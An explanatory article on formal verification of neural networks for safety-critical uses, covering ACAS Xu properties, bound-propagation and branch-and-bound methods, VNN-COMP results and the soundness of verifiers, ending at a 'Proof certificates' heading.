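# Can formal guarantees for neural networks certify safety in critical infrastructure?

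## What a formal guarantee for a neural network says

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving mathematically how a neural network will behave. Engineers usually judge a network by running it on a sample of inputs and counting the mistakes. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of possible inputs and a requirement on the output, and searches for a proof that the network meets the requirement on every input in the set, including those nobody will ever test. Such a proof is a formal guarantee. Researchers have held a yearly contest for verifiers, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), since 2020.

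Such guarantees are most valuable where mistakes do the most harm, as in critical infrastructure. This includes electricity and water supply, railways, aviation and telecommunications, systems whose failure would endanger lives or halt much of the economy. Neural networks are still mostly candidates for safety-critical jobs in these systems. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) lists uses that researchers have explored in aviation, including guiding a landing by camera, spotting debris on runways and supporting air traffic management. For a few jobs, such as classifying runway signs, researchers have shown that a network can fit aviation's conventional development process, though only up to the middle of its five levels of criticality. A leading candidate use on the power grid is optimal power flow, the calculation that sets how much each power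 station should produce. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) include it among the contest benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

### A network as a function

A feed-forward network, the simplest kind, is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list, with nothing carried over from one run to the next. The input passes through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. The usual choice in verification research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Once training has set the weights, the function is fixed, and in principle one can reason about it like any other function.

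Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network small enough to take in at a glance. It has two inputs, a and b, and three hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b), h₃ = ReLU(−b)

output = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

Since h₂ − h₃ always equals b, the output is max(a − b, 0) + b, which is the larger of the two inputs. Trained networks are rarely so legible. Bollig's second example keeps the wiring and changes the weights:

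h₁ = ReLU(0.33a + 0.2b), h₂ = ReLU(−0.1a + 1.13b), h₃ = ReLU(1.03a − 1.03b)

output = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

For three pairs of positive inputs, the network's output is close to the larger number: 3 and 2 give 3.049, 4 and 9 give 9.026, and 4 and 93 give 92.79. But −5 and −10 give 5.07, when the correct answer is −5. A tester who tried only positive numbers could miss this and conclude that this network, too, approximately computes the maximum.

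A ReLU never yields a negative number, and the last formula multiplies the three hidden values by positive weights, so the output can't fall below 0.07 for any input. This also proves that the network gets the maximum wrong for every pair of negative numbers. Verifiers automate this kind of reasoning for networks far too large to analyze by hand, often using bound propagation (working out, layer by layer, limits that the values cannot exceed).

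### The verification problem

Call the network f. A property of f has two parts: a precondition P, which picks out the inputs of interest, and a postcondition Q, which states what must be true of the output. The verification problem is to decide whether the following holds:

for every input x, if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

In the example above, P allows every pair of numbers as input, and Q requires an output of at least 0.07. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that such conditions are most commonly linear. These conditions often set upper and lower limits on individual numbers. The verifier searches for an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q.

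Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, distinguish three outcomes. The verifier may prove that no exception exists, find one and return the offending input as a counterexample, or return "unknown", for instance because time ran out. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such quick test for a "proved" result. Kaulen and colleagues note that the competition's organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

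### ACAS Xu and Property 3

The field's oldest benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which calls for no manoeuvre, or a left or right turn that is either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

Researchers brought neural networks into aircraft collision avoidance to save memory. The system's designers had modelled encounters as a decision problem under uncertainty, solved it and stored the solution as a table that scores each advisory in each of millions of situations. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a thinned-out version that still needed over 2 gigabytes, when older certified avionics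 required under 120 megabytes. They trained a network to imitate this smaller table in about a thousandth of the space.

The version that verification researchers adopted consists of 45 small networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, and the two aircraft's speeds. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

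Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a verifier of that name and tried it on ten properties of these networks. Property 3 is the one that later authors like to quote: if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not output "clear of conflict". Written out in full, P requires

- a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
- a direction within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead,
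- a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where π means exactly head-on,
- a speed of at least 980 feet per second for the drone and 960 for the intruder,

and Q requires that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Reluplex proved this on all 42 networks for which Katz and colleagues posed it, in just under eight hours of computing. Other properties went differently. For Property 8, on advisories when the aircraft are far apart vertically, the verifier found a counterexample, an input on which the network departed from the table. On Property 7, which covers almost the entire input range of one network, it ran out of time.

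Katz and colleagues wanted proofs because earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, and no number of simulations can rule out a fault somewhere between the simulated points. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, later ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters, with aircraft converging from different altitudes, and found an average of 0.07 near-collisions per batch. A single batch would most likely have found none. But a systematic search found near-collisions of this kind at speeds that the random runs never sampled.

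There is no sign that the networks went into service. The industry standard for ACAS Xu came out in December 2020, according to sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021). Boniol, Brunel and colleagues write in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) that certified tables encode the logic used in operation, and they describe the networks only as a proposed way to compress those tables. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, by Irfan, Julian and colleagues, covers a sister system for small drones. It mentions flight tests of the table but only plans to test a network.

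The benchmark networks are also not especially faithful copies of the tables. Boniol and colleagues compared five of them with the tables and found agreement on 92 to 99 per cent of the states that need no manoeuvre, but on only 57 to 70 per cent of those that do. The networks' training data came from an early prototype, so some of that gap may reflect differences between tables rather than poor compression. Either way, we can infer little about the certified system from a theorem about these 45 research benchmark networks.

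### Soundness, completeness and expressiveness

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It would be unsound if, for example, it reported Property 3 as proved when the network outputs "clear of conflict" for some fast intruder 1,600 feet directly ahead.

A verifier is complete if it eventually proves every property that holds. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" even though the network commands a turn in every situation that Property 3 covers, because the verifier's estimates are too coarse to prove this.

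Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers "proved" is complete. Soundness matters more for certification because an unsound verifier gives false assurance, whereas an incomplete one wastes effort.

The expressiveness of a specification language is the range of properties it can state. Bollig gives an example of a property that is hard to state. An image classifier is correct if it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but specifying which arrays of pixels show a dog is so hard that anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. Other properties are easy to state but take a lot of computation to prove. Global robustness requires that small changes to any input have only small effects on the output, so the verifier has to compare two runs of the network by handling two copies of it side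 by side. Katz and colleagues could prove this property only for small networks.

### From "proved" to "safe"

For a verifier's "proved" result to show that a network is safe to deploy, all of the following must also be true.

1. **The problem can be solved in feasible time.** Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every case. The contest's ACAS Xu benchmark gives a sense of the range: *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) allows 116 seconds for problems that originally took anywhere from seconds to days.

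2. **The verdict is correct.** Verifiers are programs and can go wrong. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results, and its authors concede that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.

3. **The verified network is the one that runs.** A proof often concerns a function on exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network computes with rounded ones on particular hardware. Whether the guarantee survives that change is the question of practical soundness.

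4. **The wanted property can be stated.** Limits on distances and speeds are easy to write down. "There is a runway in this picture" is not.

5. **The stated property amounts to safe behaviour of the component.** Two aircraft that meet the conditions of Property 3 are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from colliding or passing each other. Even a strong turn changes the drone's heading by only three degrees in that time. The property also accepts a turn in either direction. A network could satisfy it everywhere and still turn too late, or the wrong way.

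6. **The component's safety carries over to the whole system.** An aircraft flies under a sequence of advisories, each of which changes the situation that the next one has to deal with. When the two aircraft share an altitude, five of the 45 networks are in charge, and Reluplex had proved Property 3 on all five. Bak and Tran nevertheless found near-collisions at equal altitude, even assuming perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, a 2023 article, did prove the same five networks safe in flight, but for a set of chosen scenarios and not for the full range of operating conditions.

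If one of these premises fails, the deployment may still be safe, but the proof no longer shows that it is, and other evidence is needed. Irfan and colleagues, for example, describe networks that were not locally robust everywhere, meaning that a small change in the input could flip the advisory. Under the assumptions of their flight model, however, no sequence of advisories led to a collision.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang are among those who are confident. They call provable guarantees essential wherever a wrong automated decision could do serious harm, and they consider existing techniques usable for certification. Others have doubts. Cordeiro and colleagues reject, as things stand, premise 3 (that the verified network is the one that runs) and premise 4 (that the wanted property can be stated). Bak and Tran reject premise 6 for single-run properties like Property 3. Christensen and colleagues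 question premises 1 and 5, because the computation required climbs steeply with network size and the proofs cover only selected properties.

These groups of researchers overlap. Guy Katz, first author on *Reluplex*, is one of Cordeiro's co-authors, and Stanley Bak helped write the 2025 competition report, which calls formal guarantees essential for certification. A guarantee can be essential without being sufficient, so much of the disagreement is about how much a proof establishes and how much is left to other evidence.

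## How a verifier proves a property, and what it costs

Premise 1 holds that the verification problem can be solved in feasible time. Whether it does depends partly on the method, because a verifier can buy precision with computing time. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show the trade:

x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₁ = ReLU(z₁)

z₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

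y = h₁ + h₂

The largest value y can take is 2, which it reaches whenever x₁ = 1. Suppose an engineer needs to prove that y never exceeds 3 and would like to prove that it never exceeds 2.5. Both claims are true, but some methods can prove only the bound of 3, and some can prove neither.

Many verifiers begin by looking for a counterexample. They run the network on some inputs and follow its gradient towards outputs that would break the claim. If the engineer had claimed that y never exceeds 1.9, this search would soon find an input such as (1, 0), where y is 2, which disproves the claim. If the search finds no counterexample, the claim could still be false, so the verifier has to compute bounds.

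### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], their sum z₁ lies in [−2, 2], and the ReLU turns this into [0, 2] for h₁. h₂ has the same range, so y lies in [0, 4]. This bound is correct, but it proves neither claim.

The bound is loose because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently. But h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1, so no input makes both equal 2. In a deep network, this kind of error arises at every layer and carries into the next.

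Intervals are still useful because computing them takes little more work than running the network. LeCates and Wu (2026) use them in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* to sort the units before the heavier computation begins. If the range of z is entirely positive, the ReLU passes z through, and if it is entirely negative, the ReLU returns zero. The verifier can treat such "stable" units exactly. A unit is unstable if its range includes values on both sides of zero, as both units' ranges do in the example, and these unstable units are what make a ReLU network hard to verify.

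### Linear bounds

A better method encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. Two research groups gave it different names, CROWN and DeepPoly, but the analyses are equivalent. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. It touches the ReLU at both ends of the range and is a full unit too high in the middle, at z = 0. The verifier now works backwards from the output, replacing each quantity with its bound until only the inputs are left:

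y = h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This proves that y never exceeds 3. The bound is tighter than the one from intervals because x₂ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. But the method can't prove the claim about 2.5.

The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN picks the slope by a rule of thumb, while its refinement α-CROWN searches for the slope that gives the best final bound. In the example, a slope of 1 for both units gives y ≥ 2x₁, which only guarantees that y is at least −2. A slope of 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. The slope doesn't affect the upper limit of 3, because both hidden units have positive output weights and the calculation therefore uses only their upper lines. If a unit had a negative weight, the calculation would use its lower line instead.

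In a deeper network, the lines depend on how tightly the verifier bounds each z. LeCates and Wu's program therefore makes extra backward passes to tighten the ranges of the unstable units before it bounds the output. They note that α-CROWN underlies both of the top tools in the 2024 and 2025 competitions. Other verifiers track geometric shapes, such as zonotopes or star sets, through the layers. All of these methods can overestimate badly. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes "stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations", though it adds that the approach works well in practice.

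### Exact encodings

To get below 3, a verifier has to use the fact that each ReLU is either on (h = z) or off (h = 0). A mixed-integer program does so with a switch a for each unstable unit, which must be 0 or 1. In the example the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2a, h ≤ z + 2(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces h to equal z, and setting a = 0 forces h to be zero. For other ranges, u and −l replace the two 2s. A general-purpose optimiser can then maximise y over all inputs and switch settings. It finds the true maximum, 2, which proves both claims.

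The linear bound also follows from this encoding. If the switches may take fractional values instead of being fully on or off, adding the last two constraints gives 2h ≤ z + 2, or h ≤ z/2 + 1, which is CROWN's upper line. Allowing fractional values reduces the computation the linear method needs but also makes it less precise.

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers reach exact answers by combining logical choices with arithmetic. They assume the opposite of the claim, here that y is greater than 2.5, and look for values that satisfy all the constraints at once. Reluplex extended the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear constraints, to do this. It allowed some ReLU equations to be temporarily wrong, repaired them one at a time, and split a unit into its on and off cases only when repairs kept failing.

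NeuralSAT, a more recent verifier from George Mason University, also records which choices lead to contradictions so that it doesn't try them again. In the example, if h₁ is off, then y equals h₂, which is at most 2. This contradicts y > 2.5 whether h₂ is on or off, so the solver records that h₁ must be on. With h₁ on, y is also at most 2 for both settings of h₂. No cases remain, so the claim holds.

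### Branch and bound

The leading tools combine cheap bounds with case splitting. To prove that y never exceeds 2.5, a branch-and-bound verifier could proceed as follows.

1. The linear bound for the whole problem is 3. That is too high, so split on h₁.
2. If h₁ is off, y = h₂ ≤ 2. This case needs no further work.
3. If h₁ is on, y = x₁ + x₂ + h₂ ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3. That is still too high, so split on h₂.
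4. If both are on, y = 2x₁ ≤ 2. If only h₁ is on, y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. The proof is complete.

Splitting both units from the start would give four cases, each with a maximum of 2 or less. Branch and bound needed only three, because a bound proved the property on one branch before the second unit was split there. With hundreds of unstable units, almost all the work a verifier saves comes from skipping splits in this way.

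| Method | Upper limit on y | Proves y ≤ 3 | Proves y ≤ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 4 | no | no |
| Linear bounds | 3 | yes | no |
| Exact encoding | 2 | yes | yes |
| Branch and bound, both units split | 2 | yes | yes |

A verifier can also split the input ranges. When x₁ is negative or zero, the linear bound on y falls to 4/3. When x₁ is positive, halving the range of x₂ gives two boxes, each with a bound of exactly 2.5, so three boxes are again enough. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, which have five. It is hopeless even for a small colour image of 3,072 numbers, because halving every range once would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

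α,β-CROWN, the tool that has dominated the competition, runs many such cases in parallel on a graphics processor. It also adds cutting planes, extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations. In the example, y ≤ x₁ + 1 holds in all four cases, and a verifier that knew this could conclude that y ≤ 2 without splitting anything. The hard part is finding such inequalities in a network too large to enumerate.

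### Why the exact problem is hard

Every unstable unit can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so in principle it has 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Branch and bound usually skips nearly all of them, but no known method is guaranteed to.

The NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues explains why such a method would be surprising. It relies on a translation from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that writes such formulas as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. One way to do it is to give each variable an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means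 true. The clause above becomes

ReLU(r − p − q),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To rule out inputs between 0 and 1, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for every variable x, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Some input makes all these quantities zero if and only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on 3-SAT, and through it on every problem in the class NP.

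The NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. If one does, the counterexample itself is short evidence of that. Certification requires showing that none exists, and no known method provides equally short evidence for this in every case.

Unless P equals NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on all ReLU networks. Better hardware won't change this. If the number of cases doubles with each unstable unit, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more units in the same time.

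The theorem implies much less about any particular network. It doesn't limit sound methods that may answer "unknown", such as bound propagation, which needs a manageable amount of computation even as networks grow. It also doesn't imply that networks built from hard problems are always hard to verify in practice. In 2026, four verifiers solved all 100 of the 3-SAT instances, which had up to 100 variables and 500 clauses.

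The difficulty of proving a property also depends on how the network represents its function. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites an existing network to compute the same function with more unstable units. This makes the property harder to prove without changing whether it holds. To find out whether a verifier can handle a given network, an engineer has to try it or look at how verifiers perform on similar networks.

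### Competition results

The yearly competition, VNN-COMP, is the best source of such measurements. Researchers and companies propose benchmarks, each a set of problems with a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers then run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. The time limits in a benchmark should total no more than six hours. Teams may tune their tools to the benchmarks, but they must fix the settings before the organisers publish the final test sets.

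A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the participating teams vote for it, and the extended track otherwise. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,000.

The 2025 edition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Eight teams entered and one withdrew, which left seven tools in the ranking that Kaulen and colleagues give for the regular track:

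| Place | Tool | Score (of 1,600) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,567 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | 1,430 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,228 |
| 4 | CORA | 987 |
| 5 | NNV | 796 |
| 6 | nnenum | 740 |
| 7 | SobolBox | 593 |

α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems, or 95 per cent. That sounds close to complete success, but 1,080 of the problems came from a single benchmark, safeNLP, whose sentence classifiers have only about 4,000 parameters each.

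The July 2026 competition was larger, with 13 ranked tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again, scoring 2,344 of 2,400 points and solving 94 per cent of the regular problems. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reported its developers' fourth consecutive win, so this was their sixth. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent.

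The winner's results vary a good deal with the type of network.

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Solved 2025 | Solved 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, sentence classification | fully connected | 4,000 | 100% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | fully connected | 13,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Collins, remaining life of aircraft parts | convolutional | 60,000–262,000 | 100% | 100% |
| CORA, small images | fully connected | 575,000–1.1 million | 85% | 84% |
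| CIFAR-100, small photographs | residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 65% | 80% |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs | residual | 3.6 million | 88% | 89% |
| VGG-16, full-size photographs | convolutional | 138 million | 100% | 100% |
| ViT, small photographs | vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 63% | 62% |

Network size alone explains little of the difference in difficulty between these problems. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGG-16 problems in both years. Some of those problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's units stable. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGG-16 but much harder to verify.

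Solved problems include counterexamples as well as proofs. Of the 3,164 regular problems that α,β-CROWN solved in 2026, 1,182 ended in a counterexample. For a set of traffic-sign classifiers, the tools found counterexamples to most of the properties and proved none in either year.

In 2026 Konstantin Kaulen, a co-author of the competition's report, entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as α,β-CROWN, but reported only 544 proofs against the winner's 1,982. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of branch and bound, because the makers of several benchmarks had removed problems that simple bounds could settle. Still, the results suggest that verifiers need heavy computation mainly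 to prove properties, since they can often find counterexamples with little.

Because of the same filtering, the shares of problems solved for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers understate how well verifiers would do on ordinary inputs. Other choices make verifiers look better than they would in practice. In an object detection benchmark, the proposers replaced most of the network with a much smaller one. In a database software benchmark, the proposers merged a tree of networks into a single network because verifiers could not handle the step that chooses between them. The teams also know their own tools very well, so an engineer at a utility company or an aircraft manufacturer may not get the same performance.

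### From collision avoidance to transformers

Verifiers once took days to solve some of the 186 ACAS Xu problems and never finished others. In 2026 α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each solved all 186 within the limit of about two minutes per problem. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45. Graphics processors account for part of the speed-up, but nnenum solved the full set in 2025 on a machine without one.

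Networks like these are well suited to verification because they have few inputs, a few hundred ReLUs and no unusual operations. Verifiers can also handle several other networks proposed for industrial use. Seven tools solved every problem in the 2026 version of the aircraft-maintenance benchmark, which Collins Aerospace had proposed as a realistic use in future avionics. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 power-flow problems.

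The vision transformers are at the other end of the range. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, but the ones in the benchmark are very small, with two or three layers and three attention heads. They classify small photographs correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. The verifier must prove that a network's answer stays the same when each colour value changes by at most one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. With 100 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of 200 such properties in 2025 and 123 in 2026.

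Transformers are hard to verify partly because they multiply computed values by one another and apply exponential functions. A verifier can split a ReLU at zero into two straight pieces and treat each exactly. Splitting an exponential produces smaller pieces that are still curved, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

In 2026, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but a false claim of proof would probably go unnoticed because the benchmark's makers had removed the problems for which they could find counterexamples. The organisers also marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect.

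Large language models can have a trillion parameters or more, over ten million times as many as these miniatures. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, as VGG-16 shows, but large language models also use operations that are harder to verify. Nothing in the competition results suggests that complete verification will soon reach such models. Premise 1 therefore holds for many small controllers and predictors, holds partly for image classifiers under tiny input changes, and fails for large transformers.

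### Training networks to be verifiable

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training reduces a network's errors on its training examples. Adversarial training reduces its errors on the worst inputs an attack can find near those examples. Certified training reduces the worst error that the computed bounds allow, which pushes the network towards weights for which those bounds are tight.

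In principle this need not reduce accuracy, though in practice it does so considerably. Neural networks can imitate a very wide range of functions, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes theorems that extend this universal approximation property to networks whose behaviour interval bounds can capture. But the construction probably grows exponentially with the size of the input domain.

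Ladner and colleagues give recent figures for six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, which mixes an adversarial objective with one based on interval bounds. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proved that no change up to the stated size alters the correct answer. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network.

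| Data and largest change per colour value | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | regular | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | regular | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | regular | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

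Ordinary networks classify well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Training a network to allow proofs against changes of 2/255 lowers that accuracy by roughly ten percentage points, and training for 8/255 lowers it by more than thirty. About two thirds of the images still have no certificate at 8/255. A network that is provably stable but wrong on two images in five would be a poor choice for a camera that watches a railway crossing. Small controllers may avoid this trade-off, since verifiers can handle the ACAS Xu networks, which were not trained for verifiability.

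A verifier's time limit can leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust. At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy is almost six points below the regular network's, but the wide network could still be the more robust of the two. The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 1,433 of the wide network's images, after more than 16 days of computing on those images alone. If the property holds for all of them, the wide network's true figure is 74.6 per cent, whereas the regular network's can be at most 72.6.

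## Whether the verifier's verdict can be trusted

Premise 2 is that the verifier's verdict is correct. An engineer can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof looks the same as a real one, and any input that would expose it is one the verifier missed.

Some errors are ordinary bugs. In α,β-CROWN, these could occur in the bounding code that its programmers had to write separately for convolutions, pooling, recurrent layers, transformers and many curved functions. Other errors come from rounding. Near 2.5, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00000024 apart, so a verifier that should compute an upper limit of 2.50000001 may store 2.5 and report that the output never exceeds 2.5. Programmers can prevent this by rounding every upper limit up and every lower limit down. PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness on ordinary processors but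 not on graphics processors. Most rounding errors are tiny, but Desmartin, Isac and colleagues warn in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* that attackers can exploit them.

### Wrong answers in the competition

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, which discourages careless answers but doesn't rule out guessing. A tool that answers "proved" without a proof still gains points on average if it has more than a 15-in-16 chance of being right. If it is wrong, it loses points only if some tool produces a valid counterexample.

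In 2023 Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, reported proofs for every problem in the vision transformer benchmark, and no participant could find a counterexample to any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

In 2026 the competition credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and marked only two of its answers wrong, even though the tool does not prove anything. It samples the network, looks for the most extreme outputs, and answers "proved" if none of them breaks the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

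Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues list the answers that the organisers marked as incorrect on the regular benchmarks:

| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
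| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

The organisers scored the 2025 competition twice because some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. When they also accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to a millionth, the number of wrong answers rose from 62 to 495. Neither count is clearly right, since a tolerance slightly changes the property and can make a correct proof look false. In 2026, a counterexample whose output fell short of a violation by up to 0.0001 still earned full points, but it no longer counted against another tool's proof.

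The totals also combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples. These counterexample errors waste an engineer's time but give no false assurance. Agate's developer blames its result partly on a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The sentence-classification benchmark accounts for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 errors and 54 of nnenum's 58. Even on ACAS Xu, which developers have had years to practise on, nnenum gave one wrong answer and ACT gave three.

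α,β-CROWN's record is much better: over the two years, the organisers marked one answer wrong and 5,739 right. But if it reported a false proof on a problem where nobody found a counterexample, that proof is among the 5,739.

### Problems with known answers

Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks, each taking 10 to 75 numbers as input. For each problem they took a random input, allowed every number in it to shift by up to 0.2 or 0.5, and chose a point near a corner of the resulting box. They then trained the network to misclassify that point but resist attacks everywhere else in the box.

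The researchers counted a planted counterexample only if neither a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each nor a second suite of attacks found it. In all, 206 counterexamples qualified. In the two networks they examined more closely, these points were on average less than a thousandth away from an input that the network classified correctly. The researchers also included ordinary problems so that developers could not assume every property was false.

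Any "proved" verdict on one of the 206 problems is wrong. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave ten such verdicts when they split on activations. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29, including 19 on the 20 transformer problems. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, but neither could handle the transformers.

All the false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT involved average pooling, an operation that slides a window across a grid and replaces the numbers in the window with their mean. Both tools relied on the software library auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the window always moves by its own width. For networks that broke this assumption, the library computed wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an outside optimiser.

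The shared library also makes the usual practice of comparing tools less reliable. If an engineer had checked α,β-CROWN's result with NeuralSAT, both would have given the same wrong result.

The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark, which encodes 3-SAT formulas as networks, has known answers too. Its creator, Edoardo Manino, generates 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that do not. In 2026 the organisers marked 57 answers on it as wrong: 42 from Agate, 14 from SuperSimple and one from CORA. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, had perfect scores. However, these networks contain only weighted sums and ReLUs, so a perfect score doesn't show that a tool handles pooling correctly.

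The 2026 competition also included 60 problems from a newer version of SoundnessBench. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of them, with 14 proofs and 45 counterexamples, and got one wrong. NeuralSAT got eight wrong, and Vibecheck got none wrong.

Developers can also test a verifier without a counterexample to the property, by running the network on sample inputs and checking that every value inside it stays within the verifier's bounds. In the two-input network from the previous section, a verifier might compute an upper bound of 1.5 for h₁. The input (1, 1) makes h₁ equal to 2, which would reveal the bug even if the final verdict happened to be right. ACT has such a check built in, though the check didn't prevent the wrong answers listed above.

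### Proof certificates

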